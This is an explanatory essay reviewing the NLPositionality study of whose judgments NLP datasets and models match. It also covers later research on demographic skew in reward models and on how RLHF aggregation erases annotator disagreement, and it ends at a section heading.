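# Sebastin Santy's design recommendations and pluralistic alignment

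## What the NLPositionality study measured and recommended

Sebastin Santy is a computer scientist who works on language technology and human–computer interaction. After a fellowship at Microsoft Research working on languages with few digital resources, Santy began a doctorate at the University of Washington under Katharina Reinecke. Santy reported being interested there in how language systems perform in different cultures and how to collect data efficiently and ethically.

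In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) tried to measure whose judgments natural language processing (NLP) datasets and models agree with. The paper ends with recommendations from all five authors, not just Santy.

Positionality is a social science term for the outlook a person has because of their identity, background and experience. Santy and colleagues apply it to datasets and models as well. A hate-speech dataset has a positionality in the sense that its labels match some people's judgments more closely than other people's. They say the cause is often design bias, which means that a system works better for some groups than for others because of its makers' choices, such as which language to collect, where to collect it, and whom to hire as annotators (the people who label or rate the text). They distinguish this from social bias, which exists in society before anyone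 builds a system. Software that completes "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "nurse" reproduces a social bias, while captioning software that cannot make out women's voices has a design bias. In their running example, Americans build a toxicity filter from American sentences, and it misses "presstitute", an Indian insult for journalists.

Developers of chatbots also depend on human judgments. They start from a base model, a language model trained on large amounts of text, and have people compare two or more answers to the same request. Developers use the recorded preferences, called preference data, to train a reward model that scores answers, and then adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Santy and colleagues do not discuss RLHF or reward models in the body of their paper. The connection is an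 inference, based on the fact that toxicity labels and preference data are both subjective judgments by particular people, which someone then merges into a single target. If that target favours one group's outlook, it may affect a great many users. Pluralistic alignment attempts to avoid this by making AI systems serve people with differing values instead of one averaged set of values.

### From ratings to correlations

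Most datasets don't record who labelled each item, so nobody can look up whose views the labels reflect. Santy and colleagues therefore had new people relabel a sample and give their demographics.

The researchers took 300 items from each of two datasets. Social Chemistry contains short descriptions of actions, with judgments of how socially acceptable each one is. Dynahate contains sentences labelled as hateful or not hateful. The researchers deliberately favoured items likely to cause disagreement. They took only Social Chemistry items that the dataset marks as controversial, on which about half the public would be expected to agree. They drew the Dynahate items from two later rounds, in which annotators had written subtler, implicit hate. The correlations below therefore describe contested items and are a poor guide to how well people agree with either dataset as a whole.

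The raters were unpaid volunteers on LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments mostly to learn about themselves. In the first task, whose invitation read "Could you live with an AI and its morals?", participants rated situations on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". In the other, they marked sentences as hate speech, not hate speech or "not sure". By May 2023 the team had 16,299 annotations from 1,096 people in 87 countries, with 11,294 on social acceptability and 5,005 on hate speech. Roughly three-quarters of the annotations came from people who had lived longest in an English-speaking country. The site asked only people in the United States about their ethnicity, so "White" and "Black" in the results refer to Americans or US residents.

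After each answer, participants saw how an AI system and other people from their country had responded. This kept volunteers interested, but it could also have shifted their later answers towards the responses they saw. That would have raised agreement both within each country and with whichever AI the site displayed.

For each item, the team averaged the ratings of everyone in a demographic group. On "Telling a woman what to do", with zero standing for "it's okay", women averaged −1.33 and men −0.38. The team then used Pearson's r to compare each group's averages, item by item, with the dataset's labels or a model's outputs. r is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together in a perfect line and 0 when they have no linear relation. It doesn't reflect overall severity, so a group that judged every action one point more harshly than the dataset would still score 1. Because there were many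 comparisons, the team applied a Bonferroni correction, which set a stricter threshold for calling any correlation significant.

### Who agreed with the datasets and models

The table shows the main figures for both datasets and two of the five models, GPT-4 (early 2023 version) and Perspective API, which scores the toxicity of comments. A dagger marks correlations that did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance.

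| Group | Social Chemistry | GPT-4, acceptability | Dynahate | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lived longest in English-speaking countries | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Lived longest in Confucian countries | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47† | 0.28† |
| Lived longest in Latin America | 0.45† | 0.47† | 0.39† | 0.10† |
| White | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Black | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.32† |
| Men | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
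| Women | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Non-binary people | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.21† |
| Native English speakers | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Other native languages | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets and models align mostly with people who are Western, White, college-educated and young, and least with non-binary people and non-native English speakers. This pattern is fairly clear in the two datasets but has exceptions among the models. GPT-4's acceptability judgments matched those of people from Confucian countries (a cluster that includes China, Japan and South Korea) as closely as those of people from English-speaking countries. Delphi, a model built to make moral judgments, correlated more strongly with people from the Baltic countries (0.72) than with English speakers (0.61). Perspective API correlated less with White raters than with any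 other ethnic group, which Santy and colleagues report as unexpected.

Some of these exceptions are weak evidence. White raters' agreement with Perspective API was 0.29, hardly different from Black raters' 0.32. The paper also reports that GPT-4 agreed more closely with Asian Americans than with White people on hate speech, but only by 0.39 to 0.38. GPT-4's agreement of 0.75 with people now living in the Baltic countries, also on hate speech, is based on 14 ratings.

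The labels in both datasets also tended to match the judgments of people similar to the original annotators. Social Chemistry's annotators were largely White, female, American and college-educated, and Dynahate's were mostly young White women from Britain. Santy and colleagues take this as a sign that annotators' backgrounds shape a dataset's positionality. That is a reasonable reading, though two datasets are not enough to separate the annotators' influence from that of the researchers who chose the text and wrote the instructions. The match was also inexact, since Social Chemistry's annotators were mostly in their thirties but its labels matched the judgments of people in their twenties (0.74) better than those of people in their thirties (0.66).

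### Group size and noise

The fewer people who contribute to a group's average, the noisier it is, and noise lowers its correlation with anything else. Some low correlations could therefore come from small numbers of raters rather than from values. Santy and colleagues list small groups among their limitations but do not estimate the effect, so the rough calculation that follows is not theirs.

The reliability of a single rating, ρ, is the share of its variation that reflects the group's common view rather than one person's quirks. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings as kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). The expected observed correlation is the group's true agreement with the dataset multiplied by the square root of that reliability. Suppose ρ is 0.4, which is in line with the agreement statistics in the paper, and every group's true agreement with Social Chemistry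 is 0.78.

English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 acceptability ratings, about 28 for each of the 300 items, and Latin America supplied 281, about one for each. With those counts, the formula predicts correlations of 0.76 and 0.49, close to the 0.76 and 0.45 the study found. This suggests that Latin Americans agree with Social Chemistry as well as anybody and that the gap between the two groups is noise, although the same assumptions predict only 0.57 for the Confucian group, which had about 1.8 ratings per item and scored 0.75.

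The assumption that each group's ratings cover all 300 items seems wrong. A p-value depends on the size of a correlation and the number of items behind it, so the p-values in the paper's appendix can be used to estimate how many items each group rated. The Latin American correlation, with a corrected p of 0.025, appears to rest on about 55 items, and the Confucian one on about 86. With so few items, each could have up to five or six ratings, which changes the predictions.

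| Group | Ratings | Items implied by the p-value | Ratings per item, at most | Predicted r | Reported r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | about 300 | 28 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | about 86 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Latin America | 281 | about 55 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Men | 4,082 | about 285 | 14 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Non-binary people | 858 | about 270 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
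| Other native languages | 2,157 | about 245 | 9 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

Noisy averages no longer account for the Latin American result. There is probably a real difference, but its size is anyone's guess: with 55 items, the 95% interval around 0.45 runs from roughly 0.21 to 0.64, and those 55 may not resemble the other 245. It is also the lowest of nine regional figures, and the lowest of nine will usually owe something to bad luck. People living in Latin America at the time of the study, as opposed to those who had lived there longest, scored 0.54. (The category follows the World Values Survey's cultural clusters and includes the Philippines.)

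The non-binary row is a bigger problem for the study, because the number of raters alone would produce most of the gap between non-binary people and men on Social Chemistry. The gap for non-native speakers of English is harder to explain this way, since their observed value is 0.62 and the predicted value is 0.72. These predictions depend on the chosen ρ, but they suggest caution with any ranking that compares a small group with a large one.

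### Whether the pattern appears in other data

Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, analyzed the hate-speech half of the NLPositionality data and four other datasets of offensive language, about 219,000 annotations in all. They had two newer models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, label the same texts, and found that which groups the models' labels agreed with more mostly varied by dataset. Both models' labels agreed more with women's in four datasets and more with men's in the fifth. Agreement was higher with Hispanic annotators than with White ones in one dataset and lower in two others. The only difference consistent across all five datasets was lower agreement with Black annotators than with White ones. In the NLPositionality data, GPT-4o mini's labels correlated at 0.41 with those of Black raters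 and 0.66 with those of White raters.

Group size may account for part of that result too. White annotators were the largest ethnic group in all five datasets, so their averages were the steadiest, and the arithmetic above applies here as well. When Alipour and colleagues replaced the average with a majority vote, the gap shrank in several datasets, and for Gemini it was no longer distinguishable from zero in two of them. But a modest gap persisted when they ran a regression on single ratings, which involves no averaging. The odds that a model chose exactly the same label as a Black annotator were about 7% lower than for a White annotator, and about 11% lower after controlling for other factors. For Asian annotators, the odds were 16% and 12% lower, respectively.

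Those other factors are the main point of Alipour and colleagues' paper. A regression on gender, ethnicity and the dataset each rating came from explained almost none of the variation in whether model and annotator matched (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means no explanatory power). The pseudo-R² rose to 0.213 when they added four variables: how much annotators disagreed about the text, how readily the annotator took offence compared with others, how closely the annotator agreed with their own demographic group, and the label itself.

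They read this as evidence that much apparent demographic bias reflects who happened to label which texts. The contrast somewhat overstates the case. Three of the added measures are computed from the annotator's own rating, which is also half of what the regression predicts, so part of the rise comes from this overlap. A trait can also explain very little about any single rating while still separating the averages of two large groups. The analysis does establish that a demographic ranking from one dataset may well not reappear in the next.

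Later findings are mixed. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* tested nine models on offensiveness and politeness, and most of them matched White participants better than Asian or Black ones. It used one of the five datasets that Alipour and colleagues had used, so it adds more models but little new evidence about people. It explicitly links pluralistic alignment to its finding that instructing a model to answer as a member of a group did not reliably bring it closer to that group, and sometimes moved it further away. In *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), the closest group changed with the model. On one cross-cultural dataset, a small Llama model was closest to men between 30 and 50 from the Indian cultural sphere, and a small Qwen model was closest to men under 30 from Arab cultures.

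None of this weakens NLPositionality's firmest finding, that Social Chemistry's labels match the judgments of people from English-speaking countries better than those of people from most other regions. Alipour and colleagues studied only offensive language, considered only gender and ethnicity, and left out non-binary people because there were too few to model.

Santy and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. They write that demographics are a crude stand-in for outlook, and that a person's attitudes or beliefs might serve better. Their volunteers needed internet access and chose to take part. Averaging by group hides the variety within each group, and looking at one trait at a time misses people who belong to several of these groups at once. They also warn that the approach suits classification, and that judging generated text would need more careful training of annotators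 than a volunteer site can offer. This last limit matters for applying the results to RLHF, which relies on comparing generated answers.

### The recommendations

On the strength of these results and of earlier literature, the paper asks researchers to do the following:

- Keep a record of all design choices made in building a dataset or model.
- Report their own positionality and assumptions, as the five authors do for themselves.
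- Centre the communities that design biases harm, through participatory design (where future users help to shape the system), value-sensitive design and panels of people with relevant lived experience.
- Build datasets and models with large international teams.
- Recruit annotators from diverse backgrounds, and document their demographics.
- Adopt perspectivism, the view that disagreement between annotators on subjective questions is information to keep. In practice this means publishing disaggregated annotations, with each annotator's own label, and using models that can represent disagreement.
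- Take care in combining labels, so that an average does not erase minority views.
- Value specialised datasets and models for particular communities, such as Masakhane-NER and AfroLM for African languages, and the adaptation of technology from one language or culture to another.

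## Recording design choices, and whose values reward models encode

Santy and colleagues spent over a year collecting volunteers' judgments to work out whose views two datasets match. The datasets' builders could have recorded much of the relevant information as they worked. This is the best argument for the paper's first recommendation, which is to record every design choice, document annotators' demographics, and report the researchers' own positionality and assumptions. An outsider can recruit new raters, but can't find out which other text sources the builders considered or why they rejected them unless someone wrote it down.

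The recommendation to record design choices extends the "Bender Rule", a convention that NLP researchers should name the language they studied. Naming it takes one line and stops readers from mistaking a result about English for a result about language in general. A line about the annotators could likewise stop readers from mistaking one group's judgments of what is "toxic" or "preferred" for everyone's.

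According to their positionality statement, the team members are computer scientists who study NLP and human–computer interaction, lean towards quantitative methods and all live in the United States. They come from India, the United States and four European countries, including Germany, and describe themselves as White, South Asian or East Asian. They note that these nationalities and ethnicities are overrepresented among developers of language technology, and that they know about the harms of design bias mostly from research rather than personal experience.

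The most useful part of the statement is the team's remark that its approach "assumes that positionality can be characterized, fixed, and quantified". This assumption explains why the study consists of groups, averages and correlations, and a sceptical reader could question it. The list of nationalities is harder to use because nothing in the paper connects a particular choice to having a German or an Indian co-author. Readers can only guess at the effect.

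### What a record for a reward model would contain

Santy and colleagues don't apply their advice to reward models. Chalkidis (2025) provides a good starting point for doing so in *Decoding Alignment*, with ten questions for examining the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The questions cover which objectives the developer chose, who chose them, and which objective takes priority in a conflict. They also cover the design of the rating task, the hiring and training of annotators, the source of the prompts, any filtering, the amount of data, its use in training and whether the developer published it.

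Chalkidis found that the developers all aimed for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness but rarely explained what to do when these conflict. They disclosed little about how they selected and trained annotators, or about how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites Chalkidis's survey as showing that major developers virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

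Anthropic, a leading developer, describes what its crowd workers do in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a model it has since replaced. It says that they select preferred answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. It also commits to fair pay and safe working conditions. The passage, reproduced on ConductAtlas, a website that catalogues platforms' policies, has no information about who the workers are.

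The record should also include whether a person made each judgment and what instructions annotators received. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of RLHFlow, a common mixture of preference data with about 796,000 samples. Three of its component datasets, which make up 45% of the total, contain judgments by GPT-4, an annotator that a demographic table can't describe. The 3,603 annotators behind the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), followed their own opinions. In other preference datasets, annotators often apply the developer's rubric, so the labels partly reflect the views of whoever wrote it.

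*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) shows how detailed a record of raters can be. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. The researchers recorded each rater's age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence. Raters also described their values in their own words, wrote instructions for how an AI should behave, and said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality. A pseudonymous ID links this information to every score, so anyone can recompute a result for a subgroup.

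The results change with the subgroup. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 placed four positions lower among raters in the United States, and Mistral 7B placed seven higher among raters in Africa. Some of this is probably noise, since rankings from samples of 100 people were unstable. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 White people tended to choose models that suited the population as a whole better but left people who were not White worse off. A developer looking only at the overall average would miss this. PRISM's own raters are still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

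### Whose opinions reward models match

While a record of raters describes what went into a reward model, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested the model's outputs. Elle, a computer scientist at Oxford who publishes under a single name, compared seven open reward models with PRISM's raters and with respondents in OpinionQA, a collection of 493 questions from Pew surveys of Americans, with answers broken down into 60 demographic groups. Elle cites NLPositionality on the risk of building systems for one "average" user, but does not test that paper's recommendations.

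For each question q, Elle had the reward model score every possible answer c, and then converted the scores r(q, c) into shares that add up to 1:

share of c = exp(r(q, c)) / (sum of exp(r(q, c′)) over all answers c′)

This gives the model an "opinion distribution" D₁, which Elle compared with D₂, the shares of people in a group who chose each answer. Alignment over a set of questions Q is

A(D₁, D₂; Q) = (1/|Q|) × Σ [1 − d(D₁(q), D₂(q)) / d_max]

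where d is the distance between the two distributions, d_max is the largest distance possible, and the sum runs over the questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match. For OpinionQA, whose answers have an order, Elle used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far responses would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. With four answers the maximum is 3, so a model 0.6 of a step away from a group on every question would score 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8. For PRISM, Elle used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores order.

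Alignment with people in general depended mostly on the reward model. Alignment with all PRISM respondents ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for the larger of two Pythia models. But the order of OpinionQA groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across the seven models. The mean Spearman correlation between pairs of models was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

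Agreement between models was strong for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), but much weaker for region (0.45) and education (0.42). The headline result, "Southern and less educated", is therefore an average over models that partly disagreed on those two traits.

Converting scores to shares may also be a problem, because reward scores have no fixed scale. Elle does not discuss this. If two answers' scores differ by 0.1, the formula gives them 52% and 48%; if they differ by 3, it gives them 95% and 5%, although the order is the same. A model with a narrow range of scores will therefore seem to have evenly spread opinions, and will match the groups whose members are most divided. Several such models could rank the groups alike without sharing any opinions. The poor match with people at the political extremes, whose answers are presumably more uniform, fits this explanation.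 Finding out how much of the 0.67 it accounts for would require a rerun with rescaled scores.

Elle's result looks like the reverse of NLPositionality's, where Social Chemistry's labels agreed more with college-educated raters than with those whose education ended at high school. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. NLPositionality's international volunteers judged actions and hate speech, while Pew asked Americans about politics, science and personal relationships. NLPositionality correlated averages, which can't show that a group is evenly split, whereas Elle's measure compares the whole spread of answers. NLPositionality also tested no reward models, and assuming that they shared its skew toward college-educated raters would have predicted the wrong direction for Elle's data.

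Elle then used three kinds of prompt to steer the reward models towards particular groups: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question with the group's answer filled in. The effects were small (0.06 to 0.15 on a standardised scale), and most models matched the target group better without the prompt. Elle found no evidence that prompting reliably removes the bias.

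All seven models date from 2023, and Elle ran them between March and November 2024. Tests of newer models have measured stereotypes and demographic cues, not survey opinions, so they don't show whether the group rankings still hold, but they do show that better reward models can still be biased. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) evaluated 27 models. The leading ones favoured sentences that contradicted racial and religious stereotypes, but also sentences that matched gender and occupational stereotypes. Averaging these opposite tendencies made the models look neutral. A higher score on RewardBench, the standard test for reward models, was associated with less racial stereotyping (a correlation of 0.56) but, if anything, with more gender stereotyping (−0.37).

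*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. On its own this may do little harm, because common training methods compare answers to the same prompt, and a bonus that every answer receives cancels out. The model also preferred answers tailored to the demographic details in the prompt, which matters more for training because it would teach a chatbot to treat people differently.

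### Values inherited from the base model

Even a complete record of who rated the answers would miss the values a reward model inherits from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. (Elle and Kirk are among the co-authors, so this is not a fully separate line of research.) They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. They then compared how the models ranked two sets of words from psychology: agency words, about individual achievement (such as "freedom" and "success"), and communion words, about relationships (such as "love" and "family").

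Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. As expected, the pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever. The differences were of medium size (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The ten top-scoring answers from Llama-based models still included more communion words than agency words on average (3.7 against 2.3), compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

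To trace the difference back to the base models, Christian and colleagues used a piece of RLHF mathematics. In theory, training a base model with a reward r gives an answer y to a prompt x a new probability proportional to

π_base(y|x) × exp(β · r(x, y))

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. Turning this around, any two language models define an implied reward, the one that would have turned the first into the second. Up to a constant for each prompt, it is proportional to log π₂(y|x) − log π₁(y|x). The raw difference can be huge for junk words that neither model would ever use, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. Going from a small Gemma to a small Llama, the word with the highest weighted score was "Freedom". The lowest, apart from a formatting symbol, was "Love". "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the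 two families.

They also trained their own reward models from the two bases, using the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models had a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its biases too.

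These numbers come from small models, one-word answers and a single pair of values, so 100,000 is not a general threshold. But it suggests that finding better raters may not be enough to fix a reward model. PRISM would yield at most about 67,000 comparisons, counting six for each opening turn with four answers and one for each later turn. A developer could train on all of them and still get a reward model that partly reflects whether it was built on Llama or Gemma.

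A useful record would therefore name the base model, the number of comparisons and the training method. For reward models, the documentation that Santy and colleagues recommend also has to come with measurements of the finished model, because nobody can know where a model stands on agency and communion from the name "Llama" without running the test.

### Objections to disclosure

Demographics are a crude proxy for outlook, as Santy and colleagues admit, and Alipour and colleagues found that gender and ethnicity explained very little about individual ratings. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic doubt that people often answer questions without holding any real opinion, or make one up on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for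 18.6% of prompts. Asking annotators some of the same questions twice might reveal such inconsistency, which a list of their ages and nationalities would not.

Disclosure also puts privacy at risk. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with pseudonymous IDs, checked the text for personal details and banned attempts to identify people, but they acknowledge that risks remain. The more details a profile includes, the easier it is to recognise someone from the combination. Researchers' own statements can similarly reveal who they are during anonymous peer review, so Santy and colleagues suggest adding them after a paper is accepted.

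Positionality statements have drawn criticism in other fields. *Positionality and Its Problems*, in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, argues that scholars should avoid them altogether. It says no one can write a credible one, because the outlook that may bias the research also shapes the statement. It adds that science reduces bias through collective scrutiny, which doesn't depend on anyone's biography, and that personal disclosure undermines the norms that keep research impartial. Gani and Khan argue in *Positionality statements as a function of coloniality* that publicly confessing privilege can reinforce the hierarchies it names. Even Wonkhe's *Positionality statements are relevant for all research*, which defends the practice, concedes that statements can become tokenistic.

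These objections are persuasive against lists of identities but much weaker against a record of design choices, which other people can check. *Positionality and Its Problems* itself calls for more methodological transparency, which is most of what Santy and colleagues ask for. In their own statement, the admission that they assumed positionality could be quantified holds up best against the criticism.

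A statement about the researchers also does not change the model, the labels or the reward scores. A record can help only if someone uses it, for instance to recompute a result for a group that the average hides. That requires information about individual raters rather than about the researchers.

### Asking annotators what shaped each judgment

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on crude demographic categories by asking annotators which parts of their background mattered to each judgment. Thirty crowd workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a skincare product. Finally, they highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with one or more aspects of their identity, and explained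 the connection. Five of them also gave interviews.

The relevant parts of a person's background changed with the text. One Black woman cited her gender when criticising the job advertisement and her ethnicity when criticising the skincare one. A fixed profile would have listed both traits without showing which mattered for each advertisement. Some workers pointed out what they couldn't judge, such as the experience of disabled people. Another woman called the job advertisement "very fair", but reconsidered after noticing that its demand for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilinguals.

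The process was hard on some workers. One man found it emotional to recall childhood experiences, and a White woman felt guilty about her advantages. Others wrote almost nothing, including one whose entire explanation was "Women". The tags weren't always reliable. One worker wrote about people too poor to afford luxury products and tagged the passage "gender".

Arzberger and colleagues had no comparison group that rated the texts without reflecting, and they trained no model on the results. They also filled both texts with obvious gender cues. The study shows that annotators can produce this kind of information, but not that the information improves the labels or makes a reward model fairer.

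The method may be less expensive than it seems. Workers earned £9 an hour and took 32 minutes on average for two texts, so 100,000 judgments would cost about £240,000 in wages, which a leading developer could easily afford. The emotional strain is harder to plan for, and Arzberger and colleagues suggest developers could reserve the method for high-stakes or morally complex cases.

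## Keeping annotators' disagreement when training a reward model

Recording details about annotators does not help a reward model if the developer then merges their labels into one verdict per item. Santy and colleagues therefore call for disaggregated annotations and warn against majority votes and averaging, citing what Talat and colleagues called the "tyranny of the mean".

In the paper's own data, for example, men's ratings of "Telling a woman what to do" averaged −0.38 and non-binary people's averaged −0.33, and the paper lists "it's okay" as the verdict of both groups. But the variance was 0.55 among men and 4.33 among non-binary raters. On a scale from −2 to 2, the non-binary group's mean and variance fit only one set of ratings, from three people who answered −2, −1 and 2, so none of them said it was okay.

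Dataset builders long assumed that each item had one correct label and that disagreement was noise. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski as important evidence against this. They asked people whether one sentence follows from another, which seems a fairly objective question, and found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings. Some competitions now score a model on how closely its predicted spread of labels matches the spread of labels that annotators gave.

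### Disagreement that isn't about values

Some disagreement is noise. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025), Kraus and Kroll attribute this noise to inattention, unclear guidelines and errors, which they say researchers should fix. They would keep disagreement that comes from personal beliefs. The two kinds are hard to tell apart. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) favours releasing unmerged labels, but does not establish how much of the disagreement in its own data is error.

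Error probably accounts for the smaller part of annotators' disagreement. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Some of the rest may come from different readings of the instructions rather than different values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. These annotators need clearer instructions rather than a chatbot personalised to each of them. Asking them the same question twice wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would give the same answer both times.

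Noise does not reliably cancel out either, so a developer who keeps every label also keeps any distortion it causes. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the average rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

There is also the practical objection that training needs a target. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, so somebody still has to turn the conflicting labels into scores.

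### How a 60–40 split becomes a near-certainty

The usual way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse in *Distributional Preference Learning*. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the gap between the scores matters, and it equals ln(P / (1 − P)). If 60% of annotators prefer A and 40% prefer B, P is 0.6 and the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

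The chatbot's training then multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(βr), where β is again the weight on the reward. If the base model is equally likely to give A or B, the trained chatbot will choose A 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. With strong optimisation, the chatbot rarely gives the minority's answer, even though the reward model represents the split accurately.

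A majority vote erases the disagreement sooner. If the developer relabels every comparison as a win for A, a larger gap always fits the data better. The gap therefore grows until regularisation (a penalty on large scores) stops it. With the penalty that Siththaranjan and colleagues use, at a strength of 0.01, the gap settles at about 3.9 and the chatbot chooses A 98% of the time even at β = 1. The same penalty barely changes the gap when the labels are left unmerged.

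Keeping every label therefore matters most when optimisation is weak. Even then, the chatbot matches the population at β = 1 only if the base model is indifferent. If the base model favoured A by 80 to 20, the chatbot would choose A 86% of the time.

With more than two answers, a reward model may not give the majority's choice the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, it ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of people who prefer an answer to each alternative. Suppose 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to either rival, but A's average share is only 55%. B's is 72.5%, because everyone prefers it to C, so B gets the highest score. Without C, A would score highest, so the result depends partly on which answers the developer included.

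Comparisons also don't record how much people care. In an example from the same paper, a college-admissions chatbot can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users are well off and find this mildly irrelevant, the chatbot learns to leave it out, even if the other 20% need it badly.

### What pooled comparisons can't show

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) ask in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* what anyone could learn from anonymous choices between two answers. They prove that such data reveal the overall lean towards one answer and almost nothing about the reason for the split. Three very different populations could produce the 60–40 result above:

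| Population | Two different people disagree | The same person, asked twice, disagrees | "No preference", if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure and picks A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always pick A and 40% always pick B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always pick A and 80% have no preference and guess | 48% | 40% | 80% |

The figures are calculated from their formulas. Pooled data contain only the first column, which is identical in every row, so collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help tell the three populations apart. Yet a developer should probably treat them differently, perhaps by training towards A for the first, offering different answers to different people for the second, and collecting better data for the third.

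Saravanan and colleagues show that asking some annotators the same question again and letting people decline to choose would separate them. Their proof assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first, which is doubtful if the questions come close together. They tested the method only on simulated data, with 512 ordinary labels for each question and up to 64 of each of the new kinds. Most real preference datasets don't have nearly this much data on each question. PRISM has one annotator per prompt, so a developer using it would have to combine evidence from many similar questions.

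Standard training would ignore the extra information in disaggregated labels. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that in anonymous RLHF, the training data affects the finished model only through the share of labels each answer to a question receives. A dataset with every annotator's ID would therefore produce the same model as one with only the percentages. Keeping disaggregated labels is not enough to distinguish two opposed groups from one uncertain population. The model also needs some information about the annotator so that it can learn who holds which view.

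Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning was an early, partial response. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. Differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict.

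The researchers then ranked each answer by the bottom of its range of scores. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. One version of the new method cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This is useful for safety, but a wide range of scores doesn't show who objects to an answer. On a contested moral question, the same rule would probably favour bland answers that nobody strongly dislikes.

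### Five ways of handling the same ratings

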